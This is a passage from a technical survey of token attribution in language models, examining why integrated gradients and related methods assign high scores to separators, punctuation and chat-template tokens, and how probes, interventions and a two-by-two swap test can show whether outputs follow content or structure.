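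All of these scores are calculated correctly. The zero baseline measures how the output builds up as structure and content appear together, and the product depends on both. The baseline with $s' = 1$ measures what the content adds once the structure is in place. Testing whether a model ignores content means comparing texts with the same structure but different content, so the baseline with $s' = 1$ is a better fit.

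The effect can look large in a longer text. Suppose that $F = s\,(c_1 + \dots + c_9)/9$ and that all nine content words equal 1. From a zero baseline, the structural token scores 1/2 and each word scores 1/18. The structural token is one of ten tokens but gets half of the mass, an enrichment of 5, even though the model's output depends only on the words. Transformers contain such products because an attention head multiplies a weight, which can depend on a separator, by a vector that can come from a content word.

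### Baselines for text

Sundararajan and colleagues chose all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector would represent the least important word possible. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and suggests that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings.

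*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four candidate baselines for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT: zeros, the [MASK] embedding, the padding embedding and the average of all input embeddings. It keeps the real embeddings of [CLS], [SEP] and padding in the baseline, whichever candidate it uses for the words. IG multiplies each gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so these tokens score exactly zero however the model uses them, as in the product example with $s' = 1$. Structural mass computed this way could come only from punctuation and other ordinary tokens.

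There is some evidence that [MASK] is a better baseline than padding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and may lie close to some words and far from others, whereas BERT has learned to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on inputs made only of [MASK] or only of padding. With 25 tokens, the output was 0.05 for [MASK] and 0.80 for padding, and with 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. With a single token, neither output was close to zero (1.36 and 1.40). The 2024 paper says training probably does change the padding embedding, contrary to *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, but both papers favor [MASK].

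An output near zero still doesn't determine the share of attribution on structural tokens, as the product example shows. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* also proposes a different path, which moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding while the other words stay in place. By completeness, a word's score is the change in the output from masking that word alone. If [MASK] corresponds to zero in the product example, masking either input changes the output from $c$ to 0, so both inputs score $c$ and the structural mass is again 50%.

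### Gradients close to a zero baseline

The product has smooth gradients, but a language model may not. An appendix to *Jacobian Scopes* examines IG point by point along the path from zero embeddings to a real text. In its example, a Llama 3.2 model predicts the word "liberal", and the strongest clue in the text is "Columbia". The gradient at the real text picks out "Columbia", but IG obscures it by giving much more weight to the first few tokens.

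This happens mainly because of the gradients at the start of the path. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, where the input is almost empty, nearly all of the gradient falls on early positions, and it decays roughly exponentially at later ones. These gradients are also large, so they dominate the sum. Midway along the path, function words such as "and" often have the largest gradients. *Jacobian Scopes* attributes the concentration on early positions to attention sinks, which dominate when the input is meaningless to the model.

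Normalisation probably explains some of the size, since it keeps only a vector's direction. Moving the vector (1, 0) sideways by 0.01 turns it by about half a degree, but moving (0.01, 0) sideways by the same amount turns it by 45 degrees. A tiny change to an embedding close to zero can therefore have a large effect.

A single text can't show how common the problem is, but *Jacobian Scopes* also ran a removal test on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. It ranked the tokens by score, replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, averaged over the three fractions. A more negative number means the method found tokens that mattered more. The table shows the results for LAMBADA, in which the model must predict the last word of a story passage. Input × gradient is zero-baseline IG calculated only at the end point $\alpha = 1$,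 so comparing the two shows what the rest of the path adds.

| Model | IG, padding as replacement | Input × gradient, padding | IG, zeros as replacement | Input × gradient, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.36 | −1.61 | −1.19 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.77 | −1.32 | −0.69 | −1.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −2.06 | −2.06 | −1.71 | −1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.80 | −1.81 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.69 | −1.56 |
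| Gemma 3 4B | −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.50 | −1.70 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, IG does clearly worse than input × gradient (−0.77 against −1.32), although it still beats a random choice of tokens (−0.34). On the two Qwen models, the two methods perform almost the same. On Gemma 3 1B, IG looks far worse than input × gradient when zeros replace the removed tokens, but no worse when padding replaces them. The removal test, like IG, therefore has the problem that its results depend on the choice of baseline.

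*Jacobian Scopes* reports mixed results for IG, although it concludes that IG performs poorly for large language models. On German-to-English translation with Gemma 3 4B and zeros as the replacement, IG had the best score of any method, at −1.34 against −1.17 for input × gradient. The paper also suggests that a method's reliability may depend on the model's architecture, which fits the table better than its conclusion about IG does. The benchmark used only 20 points, the first at $\alpha = 0.05$, so it skipped the region around 0.01 where the appendix reports the worst distortion.

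The removal scores also don't show which kinds of token IG favoured. On Llama, it could have wrongly favoured opening words, BOS or something else. The appendix doesn't report the attribution mass on structural tokens either.

### What this means for Phi-3

Singh and Chaudhary computed their Phi-3 scores from the same all-zero baseline, so the same distortion could have affected those scores. But *Jacobian Scopes* didn't test any Phi-3 model, and its results vary too much between model families to assume that Phi-3 behaves like Llama.

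The Phi-3 study has some protection because Singh and Chaudhary counted only the scores inside the payload, the text to classify. If the fixed instruction came first, it would have absorbed most of the early-position effect. But setting the instruction's scores to zero afterwards doesn't change the path. Like the payload's embeddings, the instruction's embeddings started at zero, so the payload's scores came partly from points where the model had hardly any instruction to follow. Zeroing the scores also doesn't address the middle of the path, where tokens with little meaning can dominate.

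The comparison between Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium is more vulnerable. In the table above, with padding as the replacement, IG's shortfall against input × gradient was 0.25 in the smaller Llama and 0.55 in the larger one. If the path can behave so differently in two sizes of one family, the fall in concentration from 70% in Mini to 45% in Medium could partly reflect the method. Recomputing both curves with input × gradient, or with the instruction held fixed in the baseline, would show how much of the difference remains.

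The one direct test of IG on Phi-3 Medium is in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* by Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026). They built 2,000 paragraphs by joining a piece of a story to a science passage, followed by a question about the science. Their measure subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the evidence in the science passage. IG scored −0.41, so it put more weight on the irrelevant story than on the evidence. A preference for early positions would produce this result, because the story always came first, but so would a general failure to find the evidence.

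The size of that number is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues say they normalise the scores to sum to one, which should keep the measure between −1 and 1 when the scores are non-negative. Their own method's scores are non-negative by definition, yet the measure reaches 4.25 for that method on the same model. The negative sign for IG is therefore only suggestive.

### Classifiers with nothing to learn

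Applying an attribution method to inputs where no token deserves a high score can also expose the method's preferences. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 20-token inputs with random labels. In one dataset, each input was a random mix of "table", "the" and full stops. Another contained only full stops and commas. In a third, every input contained the same punctuation marks in a different random order.

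As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance on new inputs. Kamp and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds and applied six attribution methods: LIME, a version of SHAP (which, like LIME, masks parts of the input), the plain gradient, IG, gradient × input, and IG × input. For each of 1,000 test inputs, they recorded only the highest-scoring token. Counting these tokens by position and by kind gives two distributions for each method, and both should be nearly flat if the method has no bias toward any position or kind of token.

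They compare distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, written JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that don't overlap. Let $P_{m,a}^{(r)}$ be the distribution for model $m$, method $a$ and seed $r$, and let $P_{m,a}$ pool all ten seeds. The three metrics are

$$\text{Bias-cons}_{m,a} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{r<r'} \mathrm{JS}\big(P_{m,a}^{(r)}, P_{m,a}^{(r')}\big)$$

$$\text{Bias-agg}_{m,a} = \mathrm{JS}(P_{m,a}, U), \qquad \text{Bias-attr}_{m,a} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a' \neq a} \mathrm{JS}(P_{m,a}, P_{m,a'})$$

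where $U$ is the flat distribution. Bias-cons measures how much the seeds disagree, so a low value means a consistent preference. Bias-agg measures how far the pooled choices are from even. Bias-attr measures how much one method differs from the other five on the same model.

A Bias-agg score for position can't be compared directly with one for kinds of token, which Kamp and colleagues call lexical bias. A method that always chose the same one of 20 positions would score 0.92, but a method that chose only between full stops and commas, and always chose the full stop, would score only 0.56. Comparisons between models on the same dataset don't have this problem. The table gives the average Bias-agg over the six methods.

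| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Lexical, BERT | Lexical, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| All punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT has lower position bias on two datasets and ties on the other, and it has higher lexical bias on all three. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but they compare only two models, and the design may account for part of it, because a strong bias of one kind limits how large the other can be. In the third dataset, "#" lands in a random place each time, so a method that always chose "#" would have almost no position bias, and one that always chose the first position would have almost no lexical bias.

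Individual methods could be far more biased than these averages. With full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66 on ModernBERT, strongly towards the start of the input. On the same models, IG scores were much more even across positions (0.16) but higher for full stops than for commas, with a lexical bias of 0.10 against 0.01 for the plain gradient. Someone who used only one of these methods might have concluded that ModernBERT relies on the opening token (from the gradient) or on full stops (from IG).

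Two of the three datasets contained only punctuation, so the result is not evidence that the methods favour structural tokens over content tokens in general. Kamp and colleagues also discarded the scores of [CLS] and [SEP] before counting, so the experiment doesn't cover special tokens.

### Separating the method from the model

Bias-attr rests on the premise that a preference due entirely to the model should appear under every method. The methods disagree on the same trained models, so at least some of the preferences must come from the methods or from the different quantities they measure. The plain gradient differed most from the other methods on position in five of the six model-dataset combinations. In all six, the method that differed most was also the furthest from the flat distribution.

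Kamp and colleagues go too far in inferring that the bias comes from the method and not from the model. A classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and it starts with tendencies acquired in pre-training, so its output could depend slightly more on the last token or on commas. Five methods could also agree because they share a fault, while the one that differs could be right about the quantity it measures. Telling these cases apart requires a model whose actual dependence on its input is known.

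Variation between seeds makes a clean separation even harder. Kamp and colleagues found that disagreement between seeds was significantly higher than purely random choices would produce, for every combination of model, method and dataset. They take this as a sign of reproducible patterns. The result rules out sampling noise, but ten models with ten unrelated preferences would also produce it. The pooled distribution is better evidence of a shared preference, because unrelated preferences would tend to cancel out.

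The effects were also small. On the punctuation dataset, the predicted probability changed by at most 0.07 on average, whether the researchers removed the top token or kept only that token. The highest-scoring token in each input therefore had the largest share of a very small effect. Attribution mass, like a ranking, doesn't show how small the total is, because each score is divided by it.

The scores made more sense, but not entirely, on a task that the models could learn. Kamp and colleagues also trained both models to recognise whether a text describes cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly (F1 above 0.98). LIME's top tokens for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". IG's for ModernBERT included causal verbs but also punctuation, determiners and words about the topic. Both function words and punctuation came up more often in texts without a causal statement.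 No token represents the absence of a causal statement, so the method has to assign the attribution to whatever tokens are present.

### A [MASK] baseline in a model trained on masks

Some researchers have tried to remove these problems by changing the baseline, the score or the set of tokens that can be scored. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* changes the baseline and trains the model to suit it. The model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens that were randomly replaced with [MASK]. The proportion of masked tokens varies from none to all, so the model learns to treat [MASK] as missing information. IG can then start from [MASK] embeddings instead of zeros.

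Starting the path at [MASK] should avoid the worst of what *Jacobian Scopes* found, because the path no longer begins with an input that is meaningless to the model. The paper that uses this baseline supports it with this reasoning rather than with a comparison of baselines. It also describes the path as made up of states from training, but only the two ends are. A vector halfway between [MASK] and "film" is not the embedding of any token and does not occur in training.

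The benefit is smaller for BERT because its pre-training masks only about 15% of tokens and never replaces [CLS] or [SEP] with [MASK]. An input made entirely of [MASK] is therefore unlike the inputs BERT was trained on.

A trained baseline also doesn't solve the product problem. If masking a separator corresponds to $s' = 0$, the separator still receives half of the attribution. Even if the model handles the missing separator sensibly, the score mixes what the content adds with the structure's role in making that contribution possible.

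### Curvature-aware scores

HETA changes the score instead. Because a gradient can miss the effect of larger changes, Pramanik and colleagues add a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. The score of token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

Here $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the predicted position, taking the length of its value vectors into account. $S_i$ is the curvature, and $I_i$ measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the token is masked. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are 0.5.

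Curvature might seem ideal for the product example, where the difficulty comes from an interaction. The matrix of second derivatives of $F = s \cdot c$, known as the Hessian, is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The interaction is the off-diagonal 1, but HETA computes $S_i$ only from each token's own block of the matrix. That block is zero for both inputs, so the curvature term misses the interaction. Using the whole matrix would not help much, because structure and content share the off-diagonal entry equally, and that entry doesn't show which of them varies between texts. The masking term is also the same for both if masking means setting an input to zero. Unless the attention flow separates them, HETA divides the score equally, as IG does.

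The attention term $M_i$ could be more useful in practice, because an idle sink's short value vectors reduce its score.

Pramanik and colleagues report much better results for HETA than for IG. On one of their tests, which perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures the effect on the output, HETA scored 10.8 on Phi-3 Medium and IG scored 1.95. On Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 9.9 and 0.13. Part of HETA's attribution score is the effect of masking on the output, so it has an advantage on this kind of test. The results don't show how much of either method's attribution falls on structural tokens.

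### Leaving structural tokens out

The simplest remedy is to give structural tokens no score, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* does with Llama's template markers. That study compares the input tokens behind a model's answer with those behind its explanation of the answer. It is unclear whether the study also excluded punctuation, because the main text lists it among the excluded tokens but an appendix says the main experiments kept it.

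Dropping a structural token's score after attribution can give different results from holding the token fixed during attribution. Kamp and colleagues computed every score and then dropped those of [CLS] and [SEP]. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* also holds the markers fixed while it perturbs the other tokens. Suppose that $F = s\,c_1 + c_2$, where $s$ is a structural token, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are content words, and all three inputs equal 1. From a zero baseline, IG gives $s$ and $c_1$ a score of 1/2 each and $c_2$ a score of 1. After dropping $s$, $c_1$ has a third of the remaining mass. If the baseline holds $s$ at 1 instead, both content words score 1, so $c_1$ has half. Holding the structure fixed is better for comparing content words, because the score of $c_1$ then includes its full effect in texts with that structure.

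Neither version can reveal a model that ignores content, because the content tokens always divide 100% of the mass among themselves. Suppose a classifier recognises tests by their lettered options, and the attribution scores are 4.8 for the options, 0.15 for "probability" and 0.05 for "heart". With the options left out, "probability" holds 75% of the mass and the model seems to rely on the question's content, although the word's share of the full total is only 3%.

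The comparison of answers with explanations has the same limitation. A model could choose its answer mainly from the template and write its explanation mainly from the question, and the rankings of the remaining words could still agree closely. The study's main measure, a rank correlation, also discards the size of the scores.

Some of what exclusion hides is easy to recover. Researchers who drop scores can report how much mass they dropped, and those who hold the structure fixed can report the model's output at the baseline, which keeps the structure but not the content. By completeness, the content scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the example with lettered options, if the model adds up the contributions of its tokens, the output would already be 4.8 at the baseline and 5.0 for the full prompt, so the content would account for only 0.2. When a baseline keeps the structure, an output far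 from zero may be the clearest sign that the model relies on format, even though the usual advice is to look for a baseline with an output near zero.

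## Structural tokens that carry information about content

After some attention steps, the hidden state at a full stop can contain much of what the sentence says, and the model may depend heavily on that position for this content. Integrated gradients (IG), as researchers usually apply it, scores only the full stop's input embedding, which contains none of it.

### Attribution to embeddings and to hidden states

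One can split a transformer at any layer $\ell$ and treat the output as a function of the hidden states there:

$$F = G_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_n^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Applying IG to $G_\ell$ gives each hidden state a score. Applying it to the whole model gives each input embedding a score.

Suppose a classifier reads "good film ." and represents each token by a single number: 0.9 for "good", 0 for "film" and 0.1 for the full stop. In the first layer, attention adds the two words to the hidden state at the full stop, which becomes 1.0. The classifier uses that number as its output. From a zero baseline, IG gives these scores:

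| Scores computed for | good | film | . | Structural mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Hidden states after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Both rows are correct. The first shows which token determines the output, and the second shows which position the classifier reads. If "bad" has the value −0.9, replacing "good" with "bad" changes the output from 1.0 to −0.8, so the second row doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the words.

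In the last layer, structural tokens can receive 100% of the attribution by construction. If a BERT classifier uses only the final hidden state of [CLS], every other final hidden state gets a score of zero, whatever the model has learned. The same is true when a chat model predicts the first word of its answer, because it uses only the final hidden state at the last position before the answer, which is normally a template token.

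Stored content may therefore explain the comma scores from Du and colleagues, who used BERT's final hidden states. It can't explain a high score for "[B]" in the same way, because Singh and Chaudhary started from the input embeddings. But an embedding can receive attribution for helping to gather content. If a head collects "good" only at a full stop, the output depends on the product of the two tokens' contributions, and IG divides the score between them.

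Brunner and colleagues measured how much of the original input token each hidden state in pre-trained BERT retains. For each hidden state, they computed the gradient with respect to every input embedding and divided each gradient's length by the sum of all the lengths. In sentence pairs with an average of 58 tokens, the median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. An even split would give each token about 1.7%, so a clear trace of the original token remains. But at 30% of positions in the last two layers, a different token had the largest share.

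The method probably overstates the mixing, because it adds the lengths of many small gradients that point in different directions. Kobayashi and colleagues, who added up the vectors before measuring their length, found much less mixing in each layer.

### What probes find at structural positions

In BERT, [CLS] starts with the same vector in every input, so any difference in its later hidden states across inputs must come from other tokens. Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024) tested this with a probe in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*. They generated pairs of sentences, the first about a city and the second about an animal. Each sentence could express a favourable or unfavourable opinion, but only the adjective in the second determined the label. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state at [CLS], without fine-tuning BERT.

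Before the first layer, the probe's accuracy was 50%, which is chance. Averaged over the 12 layers, it was 100% on the training sentences and 95% on new sentences with the same opinion words. With new opinion words, a new sentence pattern or both, it fell to between 64% and 75%, which suggests that the probe had partly learned to recognise particular adjectives. The perfect training score is less impressive because the 15,552 training sentences were combinations of words from short lists.

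A language model's hidden state at a full stop can contain far more than a general opinion. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at a final full stop in seven language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from that one vector, and counted a reconstruction as correct only if every word was right.

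Reconstruction of sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns and 16 verbs, was perfect in all seven models and at all five layers tested. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for sentences with more varied syntax. The hidden states also encoded word order. McCoy and colleagues could approximate them well with a formula that combined each word with its position, but not with one that left out the positions.

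In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the text before a token from that token's hidden states, combined across all layers. On Wikipedia passages, reconstruction worked best from determiners (such as "the") and punctuation, and worst from nouns, in every OPT, Phi and Llama model they examined. One possible reason is that a noun's hidden state has to represent the noun as well as its context.

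Chat-template tokens can encode an evaluation of a whole conversation. The assistant header is the short run of template tokens that marks the start of the model's turn. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted this header into a model's unfinished answers every 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

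The probe was more than 99.5% accurate at the inserted header across several model families, and consistently less accurate at the last token of the answer. The header is the same whether or not the answer is harmful, so the information the probe uses there must come from the conversation. In Llama 3.1 8B, header tokens also gave a clearer signal than an inserted newline, so having an extra position after the text doesn't fully explain the result. Training probably gives the header a special role in decisions about whether to refuse.

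### Readable information may go unused

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Suppose the hidden state at a full stop has two coordinates, $u$ and $w$, where $w$ is 1 after a favourable sentence and −1 after an unfavourable one. Suppose also that the later layers use only $u$. A probe could then identify the sentiment perfectly from $w$, but changing $w$ would not affect the output.

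Such unused information is probably common. Attention takes weighted averages, which leave traces of many tokens in every hidden state, and a trained decoder is good at detecting them. McCoy and colleagues' decoder could reconstruct the simple sentences even from the first layer, before the model had processed them much.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show that the language models use the information the decoder extracted. In a further experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, they replaced the model's hidden states with approximations, and its answers remained largely the same. This is evidence that the model uses the information the approximations preserve, but they replaced the hidden states of all the input tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the full stop's contribution.

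Information that a probe can read from an assistant header can affect one model's behavior more than another's. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the header into a harmful answer and let the model continue, the best-aligned models refused more than 95% of the time. A DeepSeek model refused less often, even though a probe at its header still identified nearly all the harmful answers.

### Interventions on commas and full stops

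Stronger evidence comes from changing the hidden states at punctuation marks and observing the output. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. Both are then invited to a gala, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. They measured the difference between the logits for "excited" and "nervous".

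They replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not shift its attention to other tokens.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases stating the preferences, with their commas | −75% |
| The same phrases without their commas | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

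The commas alone had as much effect as the words before them. In another version, where each preference ended in a full stop, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when no other text separated the preference from the rest of the story. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, they had 1.15 times the effect. Punctuation may therefore matter more as a store of content in long prompts, although these results come from only one kind of story.

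Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. They first found a direction in the space of hidden states that separates positive from negative text. Removing this direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas reduced it to 82%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

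They conclude from these figures that nearly half of the effect passed through commas. The logit difference fell by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, which gives a lower estimate of about a quarter.

Their most informative test of whether commas matter only as format replaced each comma's hidden state with the average hidden state of all commas in the dataset. This removes whatever differs from one review to another while keeping what commas have in common. Accuracy fell by 19 points, so the model must have been using information stored at the commas about the particular review.

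In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the importance of punctuation tokens varies between models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on logic puzzles, each with a few facts and rules followed by a question. One layer at a time, they set hidden states to zero, either at the full stops and question mark or at all other tokens. They call punctuation necessary at a layer if zeroing it ruins accuracy, and sufficient if accuracy stays high when all other tokens are zeroed. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

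The GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks because the example prompts end with the question mark, and a decoder-only model's answer is normally read from the last position. Late in the network, any final token would be necessary and nearly sufficient. Zeroing also does more than remove information. In layer 4, GPT-2 did well when every hidden state except the question mark's was zeroed, but badly when only the full stops' hidden states were zeroed. The second change leaves more information in place, so the poor result must have a cause other than lost information. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark.

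A second experiment avoids both problems by putting the hidden state at the first full stop of one prompt into another prompt, then asking about the sentence it came from. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the transplanted sentence rose from about 20% to 60% at layer 4 and then fell. The share also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect, so a full stop that stores a sentence in one model may not do so in another.

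Deleting punctuation is a less informative test. When Razzhigaev and colleagues did this, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. They see this as support for the idea that punctuation stores context. But text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike most training data, and they did not compare the effect with that of deleting an equal number of content words.

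### Template tokens in in-context learning

A language model doing in-context learning picks up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked which parts of the examples the model draws on. They used six classification tasks with four examples each, in a format such as "Article: … Answer: Sports". They divided the tokens into template tokens ("Article:", "Answer:" and line breaks), stopwords (including punctuation) and content tokens.

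The model first read the whole prompt as usual. Bai, Huang and colleagues then blocked the test question from attending to the hidden states of one group of tokens. It could always attend to the examples' labels, such as "Sports". The table gives the average accuracy and the change in percentage points when they blocked each group.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Content hidden | Stopwords hidden | Template hidden |
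|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −0.9 | −9.9 | −23.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70.7% | −3.8 | −2.5 | −32.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.6% | −1.3 | −2.9 | −33.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.2% | −0.6 | −0.8 | −22.8 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −1.5 | −4.3 | −32.7 |

Hiding the content tokens had little effect, even though they far outnumber the structural tokens. An attribution method applied to these hidden states would probably assign a very high share of attribution to structural tokens.

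The last column may not measure the effect of hiding the template alone. In 20 of the 30 combinations of model and task, its accuracy is identical, to one decimal place, to the accuracy with both the template and the stopwords hidden, so some of the figures may be copying errors, or the stopwords may have been hidden as well. The main finding doesn't depend on that column. Llama 2 7B reached 67.3% accuracy when the test question could attend only to the instruction, the labels and the template tokens, compared with 37.9% when it could attend to content tokens instead of template tokens.

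To find out whether the content mattered indirectly, Bai, Huang and colleagues deleted the content tokens from the examples altogether. If template tokens were useful only as format markers, deleting the content should do no more harm than hiding it. It did more harm in all four models tested:

| Model | Content hidden from the test question | Content deleted from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1% | 44.3% |
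| Llama 7B | 72.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 13B | 70.6% | 65.1% |
| Llama 33B | 80.1% | 70.4% |

They conclude that information about the content reaches the answer through the template tokens and stopwords. The experiment supports some indirect route, but the labels also came after the content and remained visible, so they may have carried some of the information. Deleting the content words also makes the examples unusual text, which could itself lower accuracy.

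The wording of template tokens also matters. Replacing "Article:" and "Answer:" with random letter strings reduced Llama 33B's accuracy from 81.6% to 68.2%, even though the strings were the same in every example and could have stored content just as well. A model may therefore use the same token both as a format cue and as a store of content.

### Models altered to store content in structural tokens

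Some researchers have designed models so that structural tokens hold content. *SepLLM* (2024) trains a model in which each token can attend only to its neighbours, to separators and to the first few tokens. Information from a distant segment has to pass through one of these positions, and the paper argues that this forces the model to condense each segment into the separator that follows it. Such a model would normally use distant content by attending heavily to separators.

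*BOS Summary* makes a similar change to BOS, which ordinarily can't carry content. The method lets BOS attend to the whole prompt in a single layer while the model reads it. Every other token keeps its usual restrictions, and the model gets no further training.

With this change, the hidden state at BOS became specific to the prompt. In a test with 500 inputs, researchers could match the hidden state at the best layer to the correct input 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 0.2% by chance. Attention from later tokens to BOS also fell, by between 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 52 in Qwen3-VL.

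With step-by-step prompting, the change to BOS raised average accuracy on four text benchmarks from 56.2% to 60.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.0% to 70.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The gains varied by task. On QuAC, a conversational question-answering benchmark, Llama did better with a direct prompt and no change to BOS (51.6% against 48.7%).

It is unclear whether these gains come from the content in BOS or from attention moving away from BOS. Llama improved the most over the best competing method, even though its attention to BOS changed the least. This suggests that the reduction in attention does not fully explain the gains. Giving BOS the summary of a different prompt would be a more direct test. If the gain remained, the content of the summary could not be responsible.

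### When the pattern of attention carries the information

Content can also affect the output through a structural token without entering its hidden state. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their example, a classifier attends to the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are. The later part of the model can then predict the label from which position received the weight.

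A version with two fixed tokens, A and B, shows how this works. Let their value vectors be the numbers 1 and −1, so that the output is

$$F = a_A \cdot 1 + a_B \cdot (-1) = a_A - a_B$$

If a favourable review produces attention weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the output is 0.8. An unfavourable review with the weights reversed gives −0.8. All the attention falls on two tokens that are the same in every review, but the review's words determine the output because they set the weights.

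Bai, Liang and colleagues produced this behaviour in a small attention model, not a transformer, trained on film reviews. The model used the whole review to compute the attention weights but could place them only on the first five words and four added tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the simplest version, the model gave "A" 68.0% of its attention for positive reviews and 0.1% for negative ones. For negative reviews, "B", "C" and "D" together received 93.4%.

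The model's fixed word vectors probably influenced the choice of letters. In those vectors, "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three letters are slightly closer to "bad". The design also encouraged the shortcut, since the first five words of a review often don't contain its verdict.

Their first remedy is to train the later part of the model with random attention weights, so that it can't learn to decode information from those weights. They then freeze that part and train only the attention.

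The experiment does not show that transformers use combinatorial shortcuts with their separators. A head could do so by shifting its attention weight between BOS and a full stop, for example, but only if the two tokens' value vectors differed enough to affect later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] has very short value vectors in BERT, which would make it poorly suited to this.

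## Testing directly whether the output follows content or structure

A high attribution score on a separator can come from format matching, an idle attention head, the choice of baseline, or content stored at the separator. Only format matching implies that the model ignores the text. One can distinguish it from the other explanations without attribution scores by checking whether the output changes when only the content changes, and whether it changes when only the structure changes.

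### The two-by-two swap test

The test puts two pieces of content into each of two templates and records the output for all four combinations. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these logits for "positive":

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Unfavourable review | −1.8 | −2.2 |

Changing the review moves the logit by 2.0 − (−1.8) = 3.8 under template A and by 1.6 − (−2.2) = 3.8 under template B. Changing the template moves it by 0.4 for either review. If $F(s,c)$ is the output for structure $s$ and content $c$, the two average effects are

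$$\text{content effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(A,+) - F(A,-) + F(B,+) - F(B,-)\big] = 3.8$$

$$\text{template effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(A,+) - F(B,+) + F(A,-) - F(B,-)\big] = 0.4$$

These numbers would stay the same if an attribution map put 90% of its mass on the template's brackets. The map could be correct by its own definition, as with the product of structure and content, but the classifier would still be following the review. If the 1.6 and the −1.8 were swapped, the content effect would be 0.4 and the template effect 3.8, so the classifier would be following the template even if a map put all its mass on the review's words.

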